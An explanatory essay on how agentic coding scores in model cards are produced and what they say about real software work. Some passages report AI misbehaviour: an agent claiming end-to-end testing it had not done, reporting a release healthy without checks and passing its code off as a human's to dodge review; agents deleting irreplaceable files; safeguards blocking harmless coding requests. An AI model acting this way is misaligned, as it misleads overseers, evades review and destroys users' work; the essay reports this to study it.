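# Agentic coding scores in model cards and what they say about real software work

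## Model cards, coding agents and how a coding test is graded

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to report what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what its limits are. If the model can write software, the card usually includes a score for agentic coding, in which the model reads files, edits them and runs programs in a loop until it signals that it is finished. The score is the percentage of a fixed set of programming tasks that the model completed by itself. Many of these scores come from SWE-bench, a collection of past bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, or from tests based on it.

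It takes several steps to get from a score of 80% to a forecast that the model will handle four in five of the programming jobs people give it, and any one of those steps can fail even if the others hold.

### Model cards, system cards and addenda

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card. Most of the group worked at Google, and they were more concerned with harm to people than with software. Commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. People discovered this only after the systems were in use, and buyers could learn little about it from the documentation. Electronics makers already shipped components with datasheets showing how each part behaves under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a similar record of one to two pages for machine learning models, and suggested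 nine sections: details of the model, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers break results down by group and condition, with confidence intervals, because an average can hide that a model works badly for some people. It also recommends metrics that reflect possible real-world effects and test data that represent the model's typical uses. A single coding percentage gives much less information. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a classifier for abusive comments. The classifier's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better. The paper uses this change to argue for issuing a new card with every release.

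Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty and care of the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or accidental, and also recommended outside audits. The same caution applies to coding scores, because the company that sells the model commonly runs the test and reports the result.

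*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes model cards, which describe one model, from system cards, which describe a whole product, often several models working together, and how it performs a task. Meta, which proposed system cards in 2022, gave the example of an image classifier that might flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend content in another. OpenAI told the NTIA that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring. A recent example of a system card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The distinction matters for coding because a coding agent consists of a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits, and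 a different harness can change the score.

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. One entry in the list of corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changes "model card" to "system card", but another entry four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". The documents have also grown far beyond two pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for those two models at 319 pages. Much of a current card covers safety, and coding scores appear with the other capability results. Anthropic (2026) now also publishes short summaries. The one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes tests of honesty, political even-handedness and dangerous abilities, and refers readers to the eighth section of the full card for capabilities.

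Companies remain hard to compare because each decides what to disclose. NTIA noted that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the training data sources with percentages, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A description like that does little to help outsiders tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

An addendum is a shorter document that extends an existing card to a new or specialised version of the model. Anthropic published *The Claude 3 Model Family* in March 2024 and issued addenda in June and October. The October addendum covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the new Claude 3.5 Haiku. It refers readers to the main card for its method of comparing models by human preference, and to the June addendum for the definition of one of its coding tests. Someone who reads only the October addendum therefore sees results without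 a full explanation of the methods.

OpenAI has used addenda for coding versions of its general models. OpenAI (2025) extended the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models to cover Codex, a coding agent built on a version of o3. It published two more addenda that year, *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) in September and *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) in December. Both introduce a model specialised for code, but their stated purpose is to set out safety measures. An addendum can also contain corrections. Anthropic (2025) printed the right figures for one coding test in the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, then fixed the wrong ones in its Claude Opus 4 card a month later, in September.

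### One bug, and an agent that fixes it

Django is a widely used open-source framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Its code is kept in a repository, which holds a software project's files and their change history. Django's check on new usernames once accepted names that ended with a line break, a small fault that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes among its examples. The pattern that defined a valid name used the symbol `$`, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break, so "maria" and "maria" followed by a line break both passed.

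Someone who notices such a fault opens an issue, a ticket for a bug or request. A contributor writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository. The fix here changed two lines, one for names in plain English letters and one for names in any script. In both, it replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, review the request and ask for alterations, reject it or merge it into the main code. The project also keeps a test suite, a set of small programs that run its code and check the results. Contributors commonly add a test for the bug they fixed, so that people will notice if it returns.

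An agent given the same issue works in a loop. In the October 2024 addendum, Anthropic described the usual steps for a crash report, and the same steps apply to the username bug. The model writes a short script that submits a name with a trailing line break and confirms that Django accepts it. It searches the repository for the code that validates usernames, edits the pattern and runs the script again. If Django still accepts the bad name, the model reads the output and tries something else. When it judges the problem solved, it stops and submits the change. OpenAI's Codex runs this loop in an isolated environment that holds the user's code and has no internet access. The user can then turn the result into a pull request.

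The loop lets a model work on a repository too large for its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, counted in word fragments called tokens. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the repositories in its test average 438,000 lines of code, while the longest window among the commercial models tested was 100,000 tokens. In the paper's first experiments, which did not use agents, a keyword search chose some files and the model had to write its change from those files in one go. In almost half of the tasks, a search with room for 27,000 tokens of files missed every file that the human fix had changed. An agent can look for the right file itself and read only what it needs. A long session can still fill the window, so some newer models compress the earlier part of their work and carry on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) calls this compaction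 and describes work over millions of tokens in a single task.

### How SWE-bench grades a submission

To build the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests from each pull request before and after applying the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to each task, and selected 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The username bug is in this smaller set, which became a standard entry in announcements of new models.

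For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human solution, which researchers call the reference patch or gold patch, or the tests that came with it. For the username bug, the model gets a description of the fault and several thousand Django files, but is not told which one to change.

After the model submits its change, a grading program restores the old version of the repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the submission. If faulty formatting prevents the submission from being applied, the program tries to repair it, and the task scores zero if the repair fails. Once the submission is applied, the program runs the tests and compares each result with the one recorded for the human fix.

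Two groups of tests determine the grade. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed once the human fix was in place, so they check whether the submission solves the problem. For the username bug, such a test would give the validator a name ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the submission hasn't broken anything. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of them come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so they cover code near the change and may leave out much of the project's full suite.

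Every test in both groups must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. If a model corrects the pattern for English letters but not the one for other scripts, and the hidden tests cover both, it fails the task. It also fails if it makes the pattern so strict that it rejects ordinary names containing "@" and a pass-to-pass test uses one. Jimenez and colleagues name several kinds of near miss, such as "partially resolved" for a change that breaks nothing but solves only part of the problem, but none of them earns credit. The score is the number of fully resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks, so each task in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points.

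Their paper describes one such failure in detail. The issue was that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of task, edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. The submission failed a hidden test that ran the program with the setting off, though a reader skimming the change might well have approved it.

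The grading program checks only how the code behaves, so a model can pass with a fix that looks nothing like the human one. This freedom is part of the benchmark's appeal, but it also means that the grading doesn't measure whether the code is clear, economical or consistent with the rest of the project. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that tests alone could not guarantee reliable performance, because generated code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code.

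### Three meanings of "tracks real work"

People who say that a coding score tracks real work may mean that models with higher scores also do better on the job. They may mean that the score matches the success rate at work, so that a model scoring 80% on the test would succeed at roughly 80% of real tasks. Or they may mean that usefulness rises about as quickly as scores do.

An invented example shows how coding test scores can differ from results on real software work. Three models, released a year apart, take the same coding test. Two companies then give each model 100 bugs from their own software and count how many it fixes.

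| Model | Test score | Bugs fixed at company A | Bugs fixed at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 40% | 12 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Middle | 60% | 18 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Newest | 80% | 24 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

At company A, the test ranks the models correctly but overstates the share of bugs they fix. A manager who had planned for the newest model to fix 80 bugs would see it fix 24. The score would still have been a good guide to which model to buy, and even to relative progress, since the test score and the number of bugs fixed both doubled in two years. At company B, the ranking is also correct, but the number of bugs fixed rose by only four while the score doubled, so a forecaster who relied on the test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

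Test scores can also be close to models' success rates on real work but rank the models in the wrong order. If two models score 62% and 58% on a test and fix 59% and 61% of a company's bugs, each score is within three points of that model's bug-fix rate, but the model with the higher score fixes fewer bugs.

Arguments about benchmarks often depend on whether someone wants to measure progress or compare models. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it argued mainly that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. A benchmark with that fault could still separate a strong model from a weak one.

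### The inference in five premises

The route from a percentage in a model card to a claim about people's work runs through five premises.

1. **The score is a sound measurement.** A second run of the same model on the same tasks should give nearly the same figure, and that figure should reflect the model's ability to solve problems. Luck could distort it, as could a generous choice of harness or number of attempts. So could contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in the training data. The corrected username pattern has long been public, and a model that had met it in training could reproduce it without working anything out.

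2. **A pass means a solved task.** The hidden tests would have to accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one. They could err in either direction, by demanding some detail that the issue never mentioned or by overlooking a case that matters to users.

3. **The tasks resemble everyday work.** Every SWE-bench task comes from a popular open-source Python project, has a written description, and ended in a fix that maintainers merged together with tests. A working programmer may also face private code, other languages, vague requests and arguments about what to build in the first place.

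4. **Projects would accept the code.** Maintainers look at more than test results, because they have to live with a change for years. Among the outputs of 2023 models that they examined, Jimenez and colleagues saw primitive code that made little use of what the project already contained, where human contributors had often improved the surrounding structure as well. Code of that sort can pass every test and still come back with a request for changes.

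5. **Accepted code means people get more done.** Somebody has to write the request, wait for the agent, read the result and correct it. For a bug whose cure is one symbol in each of two lines, a developer who knows Django well might finish sooner alone. The gain depends on the time a person would have spent without the agent, which no test of the agent by itself can reveal.

A score can still be useful for some purposes when one of its premises fails. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes from every model, the models' ranking would stay the same, but the useful success rate would be half the reported one. If they rejected a growing share as models advanced, the scores would also exaggerate progress, and a newer model with a higher score might even produce fewer changes that maintainers accepted.

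## What model cards and their addenda report about agentic coding

### Anthropic's internal coding test of 2024

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed the company's previous best model, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives agentic coding one paragraph and a table of four numbers. The numbers come from a test that Anthropic built from real pull requests to open-source projects. As in SWE-bench, the model received the project's code and a written description of the change, and had to pass hidden tests. It had no internet access, so it could not look up the original change.

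Most problems required edits to three or four files, and some required edits to as many as twenty. A problem counted as solved only if the final code passed all the codebase's tests, including those for the new fix or feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, Claude 3 Opus 38%, Claude 3 Sonnet 21% and Claude 3 Haiku 17%.

The same addendum's results on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short Python exercises, show why a developer would want such a test. Without worked examples, Claude 3 Sonnet solved 73.0% of the exercises, Claude 3 Opus 84.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92.0%. A model could therefore write nearly three in four small functions correctly and still complete only about one in five pull requests. The top models were also approaching the maximum score on HumanEval, where the best two were 7 points apart, compared with 26 points on the agentic test.

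Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 covers two more models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that kept the old name and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic repeated its internal test and added SWE-bench Verified. Five models have scores on both tests.

| Model | Internal test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench score is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 78% | 49.0% | 37% |
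| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 64% | 33.4% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 7.2% | 58% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure a common ability, but the scores are far apart. Anthropic introduced the internal test as an imitation of real-world software engineering and described SWE-bench Verified as a test of real-world tasks. Someone who took each score as a success rate at work would expect the upgraded Sonnet to finish almost four in five jobs based on the internal test, but slightly less than half based on SWE-bench Verified.

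The addenda contain too little detail to explain why the internal scores are higher. The internal test seems harder, since it involves editing three or four files and then passing every test in the codebase, while SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. The internal problems may have had clearer descriptions than the bug reports in SWE-bench, or Anthropic may have picked projects that were easier to work with.

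The improvement from the original Sonnet to the upgraded one can also look large or modest on either test, depending on whether one compares successes or failures. The score rose by similar amounts on both, 14 points on the internal test and 15.6 on SWE-bench. The upgraded model solved 22% more problems on the internal test and 47% more on SWE-bench, so the improvement looks larger on SWE-bench. But it failed on 39% fewer problems on the internal test and 23% fewer on SWE-bench, so by that measure the improvement looks larger on the internal test.

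Anthropic also asked people to chat with the models and compare their answers with those of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On coding, raters preferred the upgraded Sonnet only 52% of the time, although it had done much better on both agentic tests. They preferred Claude 3.5 Haiku 45% of the time. Haiku had beaten the original Sonnet by 10 points on the internal test and by 7 on SWE-bench Verified, so the ranking of these two models depended on whether they worked alone in a repository or answered a person's questions. The original Sonnet also beat Haiku on HumanEval, 92.0% to 88.1%.

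### What a reader of the 2024 addenda does not get

Anthropic did not publish the internal test's problems or state how many there were. The addenda do not identify the projects, their programming languages or how the company chose the pull requests. They also do not date the pull requests, so outsiders cannot judge whether the models might have seen the solutions in training. They leave out the harness, the instructions to the model, any limit on time or steps, and the number of attempts behind each percentage.

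The number of problems matters most, because it sets the margin of error. With 100 problems, a score of 64% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the upgraded Sonnet's 4-point lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku would be four problems. With 500 problems, the margin would be about 4 points. The jump from 38% to 64% is convincing in either case, but the difference between Claude 3 Sonnet's 21% and Claude 3 Haiku's 17% might be luck.

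The coding tables in Anthropic's October addendum have no confidence intervals, though other results in the document do. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer from screenshots, the upgraded Sonnet scored 14.9%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 18.5%. Readers can estimate an interval for SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark is public and has 500 tasks. Treating those tasks as a random sample gives the upgraded Sonnet's score of 49.0% a margin of about 4.4 points. Anthropic compared that score with the best on the public leaderboard at the time, 45.2%. The difference is 3.8 points, or 19 tasks.

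The OSWorld results also show how much test conditions can matter. When Anthropic improved the instructions and raised the limit from 15 steps to 50, the model's score went from 14.9% to 22%. For SWE-bench Verified, the company wrote that a dedicated harness and better prompting could probably raise the result further, but it did not estimate by how much.

The agentic coding tables also list only Claude models, although both addenda compare Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on HumanEval and similar benchmarks. Nobody outside Anthropic could add the missing scores for the internal test, because only Anthropic had the problems. In October the company also left OpenAI's o1 models out of all its tables, saying that they use a great deal of computing time before they answer, which made comparison difficult. Models that reason at length before answering have since become normal, and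 newer cards address the difficulty by stating how much effort the model was allowed.

### The coding results in the 2026 cards

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, 2026, has six sections on coding tests, while the 2024 addendum had one paragraph. It reports results on four variants of SWE-bench and five other benchmarks, but its capability results don't include the internal test from 2024. Fable 5, the generally available version, has extra safeguards that lower some of its scores. The September card for Fable 5.1 drops SWE-bench Verified, on which Fable 5 had already scored 95%, and adds newer tests with longer tasks.

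Scores in both cards are averages over five trials with the model at maximum effort, unless a section gives another configuration. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The table lists the main results for Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September), with the conditions Anthropic gives for each.

| Test | Card | Score | Tasks | Trials per task | Effort | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
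| SWE-bench Verified | June | 95% | 500 | 5 | maximum | none |
| SWE-bench Pro | June | 80% | not stated | 5 | maximum | none |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June | 84.3% | 89 | 5 | high | none |
| FrontierCode (Main) | June | 46.3% | 150 in the full set | 5 | extra high | none |
| SWE-bench Pro | September | 81.2% | not stated | 5 | maximum | none |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | September | 67.4% | 113 | 5 | maximum | none |
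| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | September | 50.9% | 150 in the full set | 5 | medium | none |
| FrontierSWE v2 | September | 0.57 out of 1 | 34 | 5 | maximum | none |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | September | 73.4% | not stated | not stated | maximum | none |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September | 55.8% | 66 | 15 | maximum | standard error of 1.6 to 2 points |

These cards give much more information than the 2024 addenda did. They state the number of tasks and trials for most tests, and several charts plot the score against the cost per task. Some results come from other companies. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran CursorBench in its own product and measured the costs, and Proximal ran FrontierSWE v2.

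Model cards still rarely give error margins for coding scores. The September card gives standard errors for only two of the coding tests in its table, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science (a set of 70 tasks from scientific research). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, Claude Opus 5 52.3% and Fable 5 42.0%. The standard errors are 1.6 to 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5. Its 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 is less certain. That lead is only 1.2 to 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, assuming the scores are independent, and statisticians usually look for a difference of about twice the standard error. On SWE-bench Pro, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is smaller, 81.2% against 79.2%, and the card gives no standard error.

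Averaging over more trials does not solve this problem. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic ran at least ten trials per task and still found a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explained that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Repeating a task that the model nearly always solves adds little information. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and only a larger set would reduce it. The five trials behind most scores in the table therefore show how much a model's results vary from run to run, but give little indication of how the score would change with another set of similar tasks.

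#### Effort settings

Anthropic usually reports results at maximum effort, the most expensive setting. But it recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentary on the company's newest model. A customer who follows that advice uses a different model and a lower effort setting than those behind the highest scores in the Fable cards. On CursorBench, changing the effort setting alone lowered Fable 5.1's score from 73.4% at maximum effort to 68.0% at medium effort, where a task cost $3.53 on average.

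More effort can also lower a score. FrontierCode penalises changes to files outside the task's scope, even when the changes are correct. At high effort and above, Fable 5.1 more often made small, unrequested additions, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, and its score fell. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem but kept the official instructions for the reported result. Its text quotes 50.9% for Fable 5.1 at medium effort and 53.5% for Fable 5 at extra-high effort, so each model appears at a favourable setting. This is a reasonable way to show a model's best performance, but it is less informative for a user who has to choose a setting before seeing any results. The accompanying chart covers the other effort levels.

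#### Harnesses and comparisons between companies

Both cards also include scores for OpenAI models, and the June card includes Google models too. Anthropic generally takes these scores from the other developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it runs some tests itself. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this table.

| Test and card | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
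| SWE-bench Verified, June | 95% (Fable 5) | no figure | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Pro, June | 80% (Fable 5) | 58.6% (GPT-5.5) | 54.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, June | 84.3% (Fable 5) | 83.4% (GPT-5.5) | 70.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierCode (Diamond), June | 29.3% (Fable 5) | 5.7% (GPT-5.5) | no figure |
| SWE-bench Pro, September | 81.2% (Fable 5.1) | 64.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | no figure |
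| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | 37.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | no figure |

Some cells are empty partly because each company chooses which results to report. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so Anthropic had no figure to copy for GPT-5.5. Readers can compare two companies only on tests that both still report or that an outside organisation runs.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores come from three different harnesses. Fable 5 used mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex and Gemini used Google's own command-line tool. Anthropic gave enough detail to show the effect of the harness only for GPT-5.5. The model scored 83.4% with Codex, the figure in the table. With mini-SWE-agent, the leaderboard's maintainer measured 81%, and Anthropic measured 83% with the same configuration on its own computers. These scores span 2.4 points, which is more than Fable 5's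 0.9-point lead over the Codex score.

Anthropic had itself just changed harnesses. Its previous harness, Terminus-2, waited for commands in a way that made tasks time out 2.7 times as often at extra-high effort. A model that runs out of time fails the task even if it was about to solve it, so a slow harness can lower a capable model's score. The June card explains the change, but someone who compared the new scores with those in earlier cards without reading the explanation could mistake part of the harness's effect for progress by the model.

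By September, some differences between models' scores were too large to be caused by the harness. On the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Opus 5 scored 51.8% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%, both close to Anthropic's own measurements, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% with Codex. Anthropic also found that harnesses and time limits affected scores less in the new version of the benchmark.

#### Names that stay the same while the test changes

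Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June and 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September. The score fell because version 4.0 has different and harder tasks. The version change is easier to miss on CursorBench, where the scores are close. On the newer version, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% in September, 2.9 points more than Fable 5's 70.5%. The June card reported 72.9% for Fable 5 on the older version, so comparing that figure with Fable 5.1's score makes the gain look like only half a point. Anthropic warns in a note that the versions are not comparable.

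FrontierSWE changed its scale between June and September. In June, lower scores were better, and Fable 5 came first with 2.12, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 3.26. In September, scores ran from 0 to 1 and higher was better.

The June and September cards give different scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, and the coding sections don't explain why. The June card gives 92.2% for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the September card gives 86.6% in a single column for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The lower score may belong to Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. If so, Fable 5.1's 89.1% improves on its direct predecessor but is still below Mythos 5's June score. News reports can also confuse the two models' scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credited Fable 5 with 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which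 is Mythos 5's score in the card, though the two models differ by only 0.3 points on that test.

Other information is spread over several documents, as it was in 2024. The June card refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for how Anthropic checked whether the model had memorised SWE-bench solutions, and to the Opus 4.7 card for the harness used on SWE-bench Multimodal. The September section on SWE-bench is shorter still and does not mention a memorisation check.

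A score can also become outdated while the model's name stays the same. Mercor, a company that runs its own coding benchmark, tested Fable 5 at its launch in June and again after Anthropic re-released it with an additional cybersecurity safeguard. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points less than before. The new safeguard stopped more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on the same benchmark. Fable 5 still came first, but customers who had chosen it based on its June results now had a product that did noticeably worse on software work.

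Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding among the improved areas and says the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such reports describe real work, which benchmarks only approximate, but they don't give a failure rate. Mowshowitz found minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some of the published benchmarks and large gains on others, so how big an advance the new model seems to be would depend on which benchmark a headline used.

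### Coding scores as evidence about safety

Developers also use coding tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A model that can do a software engineer's work could in principle operate for long periods without supervision, or help build more capable AI. Coding ability is easier to measure than either of these, so developers have treated it as an early warning of both.

According to the June 2024 addendum, Anthropic classed its models by AI Safety Level, with stricter protections at each higher level, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at level 2. To look for dangerous autonomy, Anthropic tested whether the model could write professional-quality code that passed a fixed set of tests, much as in the internal coding test. It set numerical "thresholds of concern" in advance, low enough to give a warning before a model reached level 3. If a model crossed one, the company planned to convene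 a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leaders and outside experts to decide whether the model needed closer testing or stronger protections. The model would not move up a level automatically.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below the thresholds. The addendum does not state what the thresholds were or how close the model came to them. Outsiders could therefore see that coding scores had risen from 38% to 64%, but not how much further they could rise before the council met. In October, Anthropic judged its software engineering tests sufficient to rule out level 3 autonomy, but noted that the upgraded Sonnet had improved at the relevant tasks.

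A safety team takes a low score as evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous, so a score that is too low is a greater risk to it than one that is too high. Inflated scores mislead buyers, who take a high score as evidence that the model can do a job.

Suppose a company decides to add protections once a model can solve half of a set of tasks. If the hidden tests wrongly reject one correct solution in ten, a model that can solve 55% of the tasks will score 49.5%, and the company will release it without the protections. Conversely, a model that can solve only 45% will score 50.5% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise fail. The company will then delay or restrict the model unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms its staff may start to take the threshold less seriously.

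Several of the faults described above lower scores, including harnesses that run out of time, refusals, and unfair hidden tests. In 2024 Anthropic warned that safety training can make a model decline or hedge, which hides what it can do, and the company used internal techniques to get answers without refusals. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, it found that some solutions had failed hidden tests because they were more thorough than the reference solution, for example because they checked inputs and raised errors. A company has an incentive to point out such cases in a capabilities section, since they suggest that its product is better than the score, but they deserve equal attention when a low score supports a decision to release.

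OpenAI's Codex addenda of May, September and December 2025 discuss coding ability largely as a possible risk. The safeguards include training the model to refuse requests for malicious software and defending it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The addenda contain little information about how well Codex writes code for customers.

One of the coding tests that OpenAI reports as safety evidence is OpenAI PRs (pull requests), which uses changes that employees made to the company's internal code. The format is close to SWE-bench, but the code is private, so the answers are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check the tasks, as with Anthropic's internal test.

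OpenAI uses the results to assess a risk category it calls AI self-improvement. Under its 2025 safety policy, a model reached the "High" level if it helped the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. A score on OpenAI PRs is relevant because such engineers write pull requests, but it doesn't measure other parts of their job, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

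Anthropic's corresponding category in 2026 is automated AI research and development. The company no longer relies mainly on coding percentages to assess it, partly because a benchmark cannot rule out a dangerous ability once a model solves nearly all of its problems. The June card lists tests on set tasks, internal measures of how much the model speeds up the company's research, a trend line of capability across models, and outside testing. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but in the same card Anthropic judged that the model remained well below the level of the company's human engineers.

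Those two statements are compatible because a score of 95.5% doesn't mean that a model can do 95% of an engineer's work. Anthropic's examples of the model's shortcomings suggest what the benchmark misses. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough. In another, it said that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In a third, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. SWE-bench would not detect any of this because it grades only the final code.

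Anthropic has an interest in this judgement, because a finding that the model matched its engineers would have consequences under its safety policy. Outside evidence therefore matters more, although the outside evaluators also depend on Anthropic for access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. It worked without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

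METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based the first conclusion mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR had drawn these conclusions by September 23. When it published them in November, it referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

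## How success on tasks of many steps is counted

Every percentage in a model card depends on a rule for counting successes. An agent may take dozens of steps to fix one bug, each step being one round of reading, editing or running something. Evaluators can grade the final result, the milestones reached on the way or each step, and these methods can rank the same runs differently.

### Results, milestones and steps

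In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The company lists five milestones: copy the records, update the application's settings, restart the application, confirm that a test customer can log in, and switch the nightly backups to the new server. The agent attempts the task three times, taking 40 steps each time.

| Run | Result | Milestones reached | Correct steps |
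|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 5 of 5 | 39 of 40 |
| B | fail | 4 of 5 | 39 of 40 |
| C | pass | 5 of 5 | 25 of 40 |

In run A, the agent ran short of disk space and deleted a folder that held the only copy of last year's reports. In run B, it did everything properly but forgot the backups. In run C, it edited the wrong settings file and wasted 15 steps before an error message revealed the mistake, then undid the changes and finished. The company would prefer run C, which completed the job and did no lasting harm. But A and C score equally on the result and the milestones, and C ranks last by the count of correct steps.

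SWE-bench and most of the other coding tests in the cards grade the result rather than the steps. Users mainly care about the finished product, and a task may have good solutions that a list of approved steps would miss. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that what an agent reports can differ from what it did. An agent that books travel may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, but the test should check whether the reservation is in the database. Grading by result can still go wrong if the test's designers didn't foresee every kind of success. In a simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure.

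Milestones become more useful as tasks get longer, because a pass-or-fail rule gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses only the last check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim, averages 27 checkpoints per task. It checks them against the final state of the computer, so the agent can reach them in any order. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Partial credit is more useful for comparing weak agents, but the completion rate is more relevant to someone who needs expense claims submitted.

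Partial credit also depends on how a test weights its milestones. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test of office and programming work, gives half the score for the share of checkpoint points earned and the other half only for full completion. An agent with 8 of 10 points therefore scores 40%, and one with all 10 scores 100%. A test that counted only the share of points earned would give the first agent 80%.

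Step grading can reveal what happened during a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. In one case, similar to the deletion in run A, an agent cleared the largest folder it could find and destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark counted the run as solved. Their definition of a wrong step would not necessarily catch this, because it covers only decisions that lead away from a solution to the assigned task. They found such harm through a separate safety audit, which flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible.

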